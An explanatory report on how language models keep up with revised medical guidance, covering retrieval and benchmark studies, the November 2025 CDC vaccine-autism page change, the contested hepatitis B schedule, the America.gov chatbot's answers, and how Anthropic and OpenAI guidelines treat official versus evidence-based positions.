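In a study of Gemini models by Bergamaschi and colleagues, models given the updated guideline in the prompt followed the new advice in about 86 percent of cases on average, so roughly one answer in seven departed from it. Not all of those departures were due to the models' training. A full guideline covers many kinds of patient, and a model can apply the wrong part. In the study's general set of cases, every model did better with a condensed version of only the relevant section than with the whole document, and the best reached 96.2 percent. Giving a model less text may therefore remove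 some of what looks like resistance to the new advice.

All seven models did worse with the superseded guideline than with none, and a guideline for the wrong part of the world did similar harm. Developers can't simply train models to stop following the guidelines they are given, because a hospital that supplies its own local rules needs the model to follow them. Developers have to make sure the software retrieves the right edition.

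Open web search does not ensure that a model finds the current position. Bergamaschi and colleagues attribute its small benefit partly to searches that missed recent revisions or returned older and American sources. The sources a model receives also depend on the search engine. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, while neither site appeared in Claude's.

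Guan and colleagues tested search on the 721 guideline questions of TempoMed-Bench. They connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to either ToolUniverse or Biomni, two systems that let a model search the biomedical literature.

| Model | Search system | Correct on current advice | Change (points) | Correct on historical advice | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | | 27.4% | |
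| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | −1.20 | 30.9% | +3.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | +1.10 | 29.6% | +2.21 |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | | 37.7% | |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | +5.60 | 51.9% | +14.14 |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | −3.15 | 43.6% | +5.89 |

The starting scores are higher than the 71 percent in the main test, apparently because they leave out invalid and "I don't know" answers. The gain of 14.14 points is for questions about what an older guideline said. On questions about current advice, where an outdated answer can do harm, the changes ranged from −3.15 to +5.60 points. Both changes for GPT-4.1 involve fewer than ten questions and could easily be chance. In one failure that the researchers traced, the model had found the correct guideline, but it answered wrongly after a web search added other documents. The researchers blame conflicts among the retrieved documents.

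Vladika and colleagues tried a simpler method on the 512 questions of MedChangeQA. They searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for each question and added the abstract of the first result to the prompt. This raised the F1 scores of all five models, measured against the newest verdicts, by between 3.2 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 16.2 for Qwen 2.5. Qwen had started lowest and finished highest, which suggests that its answers came mostly from the abstracts. But the final scores were only 35 to 42 out of 100. The method didn't ensure that the first result was the newest review, or even a review of the same question. The researchers recommend ranking results by date and source quality.

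Retrieved text that doesn't answer the question can also make a model's response worse. That may be why the two retrieval methods in the cancer comparison lowered Qwen3-4B's HealthBench Professional score by 21 and 28 percent. This harm ends as soon as the software stops adding the documents, unlike harm from an edit to the weights.

### Reading a change and carrying it out

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, published in October 2026, uses a test called ChronoEvo. The test gives the model the new evidence directly, so the model does not need to search for it, and measures how fully its answers reflect the change.

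The researchers started from the guideline histories that Guan and colleagues had collected and kept only pairs of editions where one directly revised the other and both were available in full. GPT-5 extracted the changes and checked them in a separate step, which left 1,709 changes. For the main results, the prompt contained the old recommendation and the new evidence and asked for a concise update.

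GPT-5 then graded each answer on three criteria: whether it reflected the direction or meaning of the revision (recognition), whether it was consistent with the new guideline (clinical correctness), and whether it included every clinically important part of the change, such as the dose, the threshold and the patients concerned (full implementation). An answer on choking that put back blows first but left out the alternating cycles of five would meet the first criterion but not the third.

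The table shows seven of the 14 models.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Carried it out in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

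Every model recognised many more changes than it carried out. Larger models generally did better at both, but within each family the gap between the two hardly narrowed. Qwen3-32B has eight times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, but its gap was only 1.5 points smaller, which could be chance.

The researchers broke the results down by type of change for Qwen3-4B only. The test contains 73 changes in which new advice replaced old advice on the same question, the type closest to a full reversal. The model recognised 94.5 percent of these and fully carried out 41.1 percent, the lowest rate for any type. It carried out 72.0 percent of the changes that only removed a recommendation, probably because there was less to get right. There were so few cases of each type that the differences across all 12 types could be due to chance, although the difference between replacement and removal remained statistically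 significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Old advice was less common than missing new advice. It appeared in 5.9 percent of Qwen3-4B's answers, and more often when a guideline had changed the strength of a recommendation (10.7 percent) than when it had added something (3.0 percent). The old recommendation was in the prompt, so the test can't show whether the model took the old advice from there or from its training.

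The researchers then tried stronger instructions, telling Qwen3-4B to put the updated evidence ahead of any conflicting older advice. The share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9 to 4.3 percent, and the share that mixed incompatible old and new advice fell from 4.5 to 2.7 percent. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2 to 82.6 percent. But the share of changes carried out in full rose only from 58.5 to 59.3 percent, which could be chance. A firm instruction seems to help a model drop the old advice but not to state all of the new. It takes little effort to add, so it is still worth including.

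For both Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.6 Sol, most answers that did not fully carry out the change were still clinically acceptable. Two physicians, an orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon, checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers without seeing GPT-5's grades. They judged that 144 did not fully carry out the change. Of those, they judged 61 clinically incorrect and 83 incomplete but acceptable. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the full change in 22.1 percent of its answers but was clinically incorrect in only 8.4 percent.

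The request for a concise answer may also have lowered the scores. Qwen3-4B did worse on longer recommendations, which contain more details to leave out, and a doctor who wanted those details could ask for them. Another weakness is that the test relied heavily on GPT-5 for both construction and grading, though GPT-5.6 Sol regraded all of Qwen3-4B's answers and found nearly the same gap. Even on a generous reading, the best model gave clinically incorrect advice about one time in twelve when the relevant evidence was in its prompt, so a developer can't assume that retrieving the right guideline solves the problem.

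### Keeping a model current

All of these methods except general retraining and open web search depend on someone noticing that a position has changed. For a medical product, a developer could assign a person to each subject to follow the relevant bodies, using software that compares editions and flags differences. That person should follow the bodies themselves and not just their web pages, or they could miss a newer document elsewhere, as Epstein's software did with rheumatic fever.

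Fine-tuning material has to be updated separately, because a developer can reuse old examples and rating guides from one model to the next. One safeguard is to label each example or rule that states an official position with the name of the body, the date of the position and a review date. If nobody had confirmed the position by the review date, the developer would leave that example or rule out of the next training run. By the Spanish estimates, about 8 percent of recommendations go out of date within a year, so a yearly check is reasonable for most subjects, but far too slow for lung cancer, where the guidelines change every few months.

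The developer could also use the record to identify which existing models had learned an expired rule, and give those models an instruction stating the current advice until the next model is released. Outsiders can't tell whether any company keeps such records.

Some publishers now revise their guidance continually instead of every few years. BMJ Best Practice, the reference work behind the Gemini study, is revised this way, and medical researchers call such guidelines "living". Living guidelines work well with retrieval because the software can always fetch the latest version from the same place. But they may add to the outdated material in pretraining data, since each revision leaves another superseded version for a web crawl to collect. Publishers can reduce that problem by dating every version and marking old ones as replaced.

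Finally, the model can say in its answer who issued the advice and when. If it writes "In 2020 the American Heart Association advised abdominal thrusts" instead of "use abdominal thrusts", a user in 2026 can see that the advice is old enough to check. This helps even when the model is wrong, as long as the date is right.

A chatbot's citations don't always show where its claims came from. Amani and colleagues checked the claims in chatbots' search-based answers against the web pages each chatbot had retrieved. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 percent of claims matched a page that was retrieved but not cited. At least 15 to 20 percent of all claims matched no retrieved page, and these scored lowest for factual accuracy. Having the software copy the official body's name and the date from the retrieved document is safer than having the model generate them.

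## Official changes that other experts reject

Updating a model usually means teaching it the newest official position, which is a poor goal if that position has less support than the one it replaced. In November 2025, the US health department changed what the CDC's website told parents about vaccines and autism, and scientists and paediatricians complained that the new position had less support than the old one.

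### The CDC page on vaccines and autism

The CDC's page on vaccines and autism used to open with the statement that studies had shown no link between the two, followed by a large heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism". On 19 November 2025, the CDC replaced the opening with one that describes the heading's claim as "not an evidence-based claim because studies have not ruled out the possibility" of a link. The Los Angeles Times' *CDC replaces website on vaccines and autism with false and misleading statements* prints both versions.

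The heading is still there, with an asterisk, so the opening contradicts it, much as the psychiatric manual contradicted itself on a single page after the 1973 decision. According to a note at the bottom of the page, the heading stayed because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. The chair was Bill Cassidy, a Republican and physician who had cast the deciding vote to advance Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointment as health secretary.

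The CDC had previously changed this page only after consulting its own specialists in immunisation and developmental disabilities. This time, political appointees at the health department devised the new text and told an employee in the acting director's office to post it, according to agency officials quoted in CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*. Kennedy later told *The New York Times* that he had ordered the change himself.

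Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the health department, called the change "a common-sense update". He argued that studies had not definitively ruled out an association between vaccines and autism, and that public health agencies had ignored or dismissed some research on how vaccines might cause it. Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group that Kennedy founded, welcomed "the biggest health reversal of our lifetime".

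Susan Kressly, the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, replied that more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, carried out by independent researchers in seven countries and covering over 5.6 million people, clearly showed no link between vaccines and autism. Debra Houry, who had resigned as the CDC's chief medical officer that August, said she would not trust the agency's information on autism. CIDRAP News quotes both in *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. Alison Singer, the president of the Autism Science Foundation, also objected, saying that a change of administration does not change the facts.

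The evidence strongly supports the experts who reject the change. The theory that vaccines cause autism goes back to a 1998 study of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. That study turned out to be fraudulent and has been retracted. Later research has found no more autism among vaccinated people than among unvaccinated people. The new page mentions that autism diagnoses rose along with the number of vaccines given to infants, but several researchers think that a broader definition of autism and better monitoring explain the rise.

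Nixon's argument depends on the words "ruled out". Singer conceded that no study can show that one thing does not cause another, and a made-up example shows why. Suppose that researchers compare 100,000 vaccinated children with 100,000 unvaccinated ones and find 2,000 with autism in each group. The ratio of the two risks is exactly 1. Its 95 percent confidence interval is

exp(±1.96 × √(2 × (1/2,000 − 1/100,000)))

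or 0.94 to 1.06, so the result is compatible with 6 percent more autism among the vaccinated children. With ten times as many children in each group, the interval narrows to between 0.98 and 1.02, but no study is large enough to close it. By the new page's standard, then, no amount of research could ever support the old statement. The same interval also fails to rule out that vaccines prevent autism.

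A fairer version of Nixon's point is that the evidence must be stronger for some vaccines than for others, because a sentence about "vaccines" covers all of them and each study covers only some. That would be a good reason to state the evidence for each vaccine separately, but not to withdraw the statement for the measles vaccine, the one blamed in the 1998 study.

### The childhood vaccine schedule

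The CDC also publishes a schedule of recommended childhood vaccines, with advice from a committee of outside experts. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee, which he called little more than a rubber stamp, and appointed replacements. In December the new members voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B shot for every baby at birth, and the CDC dropped the recommendation. In January 2026 the CDC overhauled the rest of the schedule and sorted the vaccines into three categories.

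The American Academy of Pediatrics, which publishes a rival schedule that keeps the birth dose, sued with other groups. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy of the federal court in Massachusetts paused the December vote, the January schedule and the appointments of the new committee members. He found that the committee had probably broken a law requiring balanced advisory panels. His order restored the earlier schedule, including the shot for every newborn. The government appealed, and the order still stood at the end of September 2026, according to CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, by the physician Céline Gounder.

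The federal position on newborns has therefore changed twice in about three months. The second change came from a judge, who ruled on the make-up of a committee, not on the benefits of the shot. After the ruling, the newest official documents no longer matched the official position, because the CDC's December fact sheets were newer than the schedule the court had restored.

### What chatbots told people afterwards

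The White House launched America.gov, a chatbot for questions about the federal government, on 29 September 2026. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, retrieves text from about 29,000 government websites, and is billed as answering only from official sources. The same day, Kennedy told a conference that AI could give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor in the country could.

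Gounder sent the chatbot 37 questions. When she asked about vaccines and autism, its answer began, "CDC pages currently do not all say the same thing." Some of those pages still say there is no link, and the chatbot quoted both versions without choosing between them. It mentioned that health officials in New York and Colorado considered the new wording inconsistent with the research, and added that it could not verify any single federal conclusion covering every vaccine.

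The chatbot did worse on questions about the hepatitis B shot. Gounder asked in three ways, and each answer advised her to prefer the December 2025 fact sheets and did not mention the court order. The chatbot also presented the paused January schedule as the CDC's new one. When she asked how it chose between sources, its answer put the agency in charge of the programme first and the most recent official source second. Although a chatbot's account of its own rules is generated text and may not describe what the software does, this one is consistent with the error.

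It does not fit an error about insulin. The chatbot told Gounder that most Medicare drug plans cap insulin at $35 a month, but only "participating plans". That phrase describes a voluntary pilot from 2021, which about 38 percent of plans joined. Congress extended the cap to every plan in 2022. The chatbot gave an outdated rule on insulin but one that was too new on hepatitis B, so telling it to prefer older or newer documents would not have fixed both mistakes.

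Many of its other answers were good. It told a user with chest pain and a numb arm to call emergency services, and when asked about a toddler who had swallowed blood pressure pills, it gave the number for Poison Control first. It was also right about raw milk and smoking. Gounder described individual answers but gave no overall score, so the test cannot show how often the chatbot is wrong. She advised using it for forms and deadlines and taking health questions to a doctor.

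A chatbot limited to official sources can contradict the politicians in charge. Cameron's *Trump launches government chatbot that contradicts some of his claims* reports that America.gov contradicted President Trump on tariffs, immigration and election fraud, largely by citing federal figures. But a chatbot's owner can change which questions the chatbot answers. On its first day, America.gov answered that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election. On the second day, it replied that it did not provide commentary on past elections, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*. Nobody outside the government knows whether someone had changed its settings. If so, they probably changed an instruction or a filter, because retraining a model takes much longer than a day.

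Two weeks later, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania published an informal test of ChatGPT. Ross (2026), in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*, reports that ChatGPT strongly recommended the vaccine and answered that the best available evidence shows it does not cause autism. That answer departed from the CDC's changed page on autism, but ChatGPT still cited the CDC for the two recommended doses, the first at 12 to 15 months and the second at 4 to 6 years.

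The researchers also pressed ChatGPT for help refusing the vaccine. When they asked for papers showing the vaccine's health risks, it wrote that it would separate real side effects from retracted findings, but it listed no papers. When they asked what to tell a doctor in support of not vaccinating, it suggested bringing the child's medical history. It did find a paediatric practice in Philadelphia that accepts unvaccinated children, but added that the doctors there would not necessarily sign exemptions.

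America.gov's software is built to fetch government pages, so its quotations came from retrieval, though the models may have filled gaps from training. The Philadelphia practice probably came from a web search too. ChatGPT's answer on autism could have come from training or a search. It might have learned the CDC's old statement in training, based its answer on the studies, or found a page by the Academy, and the wording would be much the same in each case.

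### When the older answer is the better one

Without web search, a model trained only on text from before 19 November 2025 would probably say that vaccines do not cause autism and that the CDC agrees. The claim about the CDC is a frozen position, because one of the agency's main pages no longer supports it, but the evidence still shows that vaccines do not cause autism. An automatic check that compared the answer with the newest version of the page would mark both claims wrong.

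A model cannot recognise such cases from the date of the change. The American Heart Association changed its advice on choking on 22 October 2025, four weeks before the CDC changed its page on autism. Claude Haiku 4.5, whose training data ends in July 2025, could have learned only the old position on both subjects. The old position is weaker on choking but stronger on autism because of how the two bodies reached their decisions. The association cited a study and published its reasoning, while Nixon's explanation of the CDC's change rested on what earlier studies had failed to rule out.

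A model's answer about the hepatitis B shot can get worse and then better as its training cutoff becomes more recent. The table shows what models with three different cutoffs could have learned about federal advice on the shot.

| Training data ends | Federal advice on the shot at that date | Same as the advice in force in late September 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | For every newborn | Yes |
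| February 2026 | No longer for every newborn | No |
| June 2026 | For every newborn, by court order | Yes |

The model in the first row gives the right answer only by luck, because it could not have learned of either change. If the government wins its appeal, the answers in the first and third rows will be wrong about federal advice and the second will be right, even if the medical evidence on the shot has not changed.

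Disputed official changes complicate the fixes that work for outdated positions when experts accept the new one. A developer who fine-tunes a model on every official change would teach it the new CDC wording along with the new choking advice. An instruction to give "the advice in force on this date" works well for a tax deadline but could lead a model to repeat the altered page as fact. Software that compares editions of a page can detect changes in the text, but a person still has to decide whether the model should adopt them.

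### Three rules for a disputed position

Developers could tell a model to follow the current official source, to follow the weight of the evidence even when an official body disagrees, or to report who holds which position and since when. The table shows the answer each rule would have produced at a difficult moment in three of the disputes.

| Rule | Is homosexuality a disorder? (1970) | Do masks protect the public? (March 2020) | Do vaccines cause autism? (December 2025) |
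|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the official source | Yes | No, and health workers need them | Studies have not ruled it out |
| Follow the evidence | Hooker's blind comparison found no sign of it, but the answer depends on the definition | Probably a little, though nobody has shown it | More than 40 studies found no link |
| Report who says what | Psychiatrists have listed it as one since 1952; Hooker's 1957 study disagrees | The Surgeon General has said no since February, during a shortage | The CDC said no until November; paediatricians still do |

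#### Following the official source

Official positions are public and usually dated, so anyone can check a model's report of them more easily than its own weighing of the evidence. Official bodies also answer to courts and legislatures, and Murphy's order came within about three months of the change it paused. Also, most medical questions are not in dispute. A model allowed to overrule official bodies will sometimes do so when they are right. The eight older models that Vladika and colleagues tested often failed to match the verdicts of Cochrane reviews when they had no documents to consult.

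But the rule works only when there is one official source, and often there are several. The CDC and the WHO gave opposite advice on masks for two months in 2020, and America.gov found that the CDC contradicted itself. Choosing the newest document resolves such conflicts correctly only by chance. A more serious problem is that whoever controls the official body also controls the model's answers, as Kennedy's order shows. And when the body is slow to change, so is the model. In 1970, a model following the rule would have told gay people they were ill, though Hooker's results had been published thirteen years earlier. Its answer would have changed in December 1973, without any new study of that kind.

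#### Following the evidence

A model that followed the evidence would have had no reason to change its answer on vaccines and autism between 18 and 20 November 2025, because the studies had not changed. In the spring of 2020, such a model could also have avoided repeating the WHO's mistaken "fact check" that the coronavirus was not airborne, if it had given enough weight to the scientists who disagreed.

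That condition is hard to meet, because a model learns what the evidence is from text, and official positions shape what people write. A model trained on the psychiatric literature of 1970 would have seen many more case reports by psychoanalysts than papers like Hooker's, and might have concluded that the weight of the evidence favoured the diagnosis. People who reject sound advice also believe they are following the evidence. Nixon described the new CDC page as a return to "gold standard science".

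Evidence also can't answer every question. Hooker could show that gay men were as well adjusted as other men, but not what should count as a disorder. In March 2020 the evidence on masks for healthy people was too weak for a confident recommendation, but people still had to decide whether to wear one to the shops. A model that only weighed the studies could have given them little beyond a statement of uncertainty.

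An official position can itself count as evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. For the CDC page, it gives

odds of a link after the change = odds before × P(change | link) / P(change | no link)

Suppose that someone who has read the studies puts the chance of a link at 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the CDC's scientists would rewrite the page half of the time if there were a link, and 1 percent of the time if there were none. The rewrite would then be 50 times as likely if there were a link, so it should raise the chance of one to about 5 percent, which is enough to make the scientists' reasons worth reading closely. But if an official who already believed in the link would have ordered the rewrite in either case, that ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 1 in 1,000. The real ratio is probably close to 1, because Kennedy had promoted the theory before he took office, and Houry said that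 the agency's scientists had no part in the change.

The same reasoning applies to masks. The shortage gave the Surgeon General a reason to discourage people from buying them whether or not they worked, so his tweet was weak evidence about what masks do. Socarides could have made this argument, with some justification, against the psychiatrists' 1973 vote, which followed three years of protests. But a reader who discounts the vote still has to consider the earlier evidence, including Hooker's study.

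A model can apply this test only if it has learned how a change came about. The new CDC page does not show who wrote it, though journalists found out within a day. For a change that gets less press coverage, a model might have only the new text.

#### Reporting who says what

A statement such as "the CDC said this until 19 November 2025" remains true whatever the agency does next. It also lets a user see that there is a dispute, which the other two rules don't guarantee. America.gov answered this way on autism, and that answer was much better than its answer on hepatitis B. For masks in April 2020, this approach would have been the most useful of the three, because a user could have learned that the CDC and the WHO disagreed and why.

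The weakness of this approach is that listing positions can make a one-sided question look open. *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025), from the health research organisation KFF, reports that in KFF's April 2025 poll, 63 percent of American adults had heard the claim that the measles vaccine had been proven to cause autism. Fewer than 5 percent thought the claim was definitely true, but most answered only "probably true" or "probably false". A parent in that uncertain majority who reads two official quotations and no verdict may become less sure. This matters because parents who believed false claims about vaccines were twice as likely to delay or skip vaccinations.

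Reporting a reversal without explaining the reasons for it can also do harm. KFF found that when official guidance changes, people online often present the change as proof that the earlier statements were lies. Saying only that "the CDC used to deny this" encourages readers to draw the same conclusion.

Someone also has to decide whose positions to include. In 1970, a model that listed only the positions of official bodies would have left out Hooker's and given the same answer as under the first rule. A model that listed everyone's positions in 1974 would have had to include those of the 3,810 psychiatrists who had voted to keep the diagnosis.

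#### Matching the rule to the question

Part of the disagreement goes away once a model separates what officials decide from what they describe. Official acts, including Murphy's order, determine whether the government recommends the hepatitis B shot for every newborn, so a model should answer that from the complete official record. No official act can change whether vaccines cause autism, so a model should answer that from the evidence and report the CDC's position as a separate fact.

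A good answer to the autism question could be quite short. It would first give the evidence, which is that studies of millions of children have found no link. It would then include that the CDC agreed until November 2025, when the health secretary ordered a change to one of its pages, and that the Academy rejects the change. This would give the parent a verdict as well as the dispute.

The 1973 question was harder because it combined both types. The association decided what the manual listed, and how well gay men functioned was a matter of fact. But whether a condition without distress or impairment should count as a disorder was largely a value judgement. A model could have answered the first two questions plainly in 1970. On the third, it could fairly have done no more than set out the competing definitions and what followed from each.

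### What developers have put in writing

Anthropic comes closest to the second rule. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values the company wants its models to have, says Claude's confidence should match the strength of the evidence and arguments, even when this conflicts with "the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It says Claude should also "disagree with experts when it has good reason to", and it treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. By that standard, Claude should not give a parent two conflicting CDC pages without saying which one the evidence better supports.

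Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that nudging them could affect society as a whole. By default, Claude should keep its personal opinions on contested political topics such as abortion to itself. Whether vaccines cause autism is also politically contested in the United States, but it is a question of fact, so Claude should still answer it plainly. This default would apply more naturally to the value judgement in the 1973 dispute.

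The constitution doesn't specify how much weight a particular CDC page should get. Anthropic says it may give Claude separate guidelines on judging search results of differing reliability, and that it may use some guidelines in training without publishing them widely.

OpenAI issued the newest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. Models should be open about what they know and do not know, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The new version also keeps objectivity as one of its firmer defaults. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. A parent who sounds sceptical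 of vaccines should therefore get the same facts as anyone else.

One of the new examples makes a similar point about politics. A user who earlier identified as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. The good answer gives the arguments of supporters and critics, and the bad one adopts the critics' view without being asked. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the example and complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. That criticism applies here, because presenting both sides is easy to defend for a court ruling but would be a poor answer on vaccines and autism.

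The older version, quoted by TechRadar, asks for "factual accuracy and reliability" as well as significant viewpoints from reliable sources. Those aims used to be compatible on vaccines, because the CDC was both an official source and an accurate one. Since November 2025, a model that treats every CDC page as reliable has had to choose between them. In August 2026, OpenAI also clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). This is relevant when a user asks which vaccine causes autism and cites the CDC's page as proof that one does.

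In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI also commits to giving ChatGPT users "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". OpenAI lists this among its red-line principles, which thezvi reports are unchanged in the new version. It encourages developers who build on its models to honour the commitment but does not require them to.

OpenAI promises not to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT through its own system messages, the instructions it places before a conversation. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that an explicit instruction can override. A health agency that built a chatbot on an OpenAI model could probably tell it to answer only from the agency's own pages. Parents using it would then get whatever was on those pages that day.
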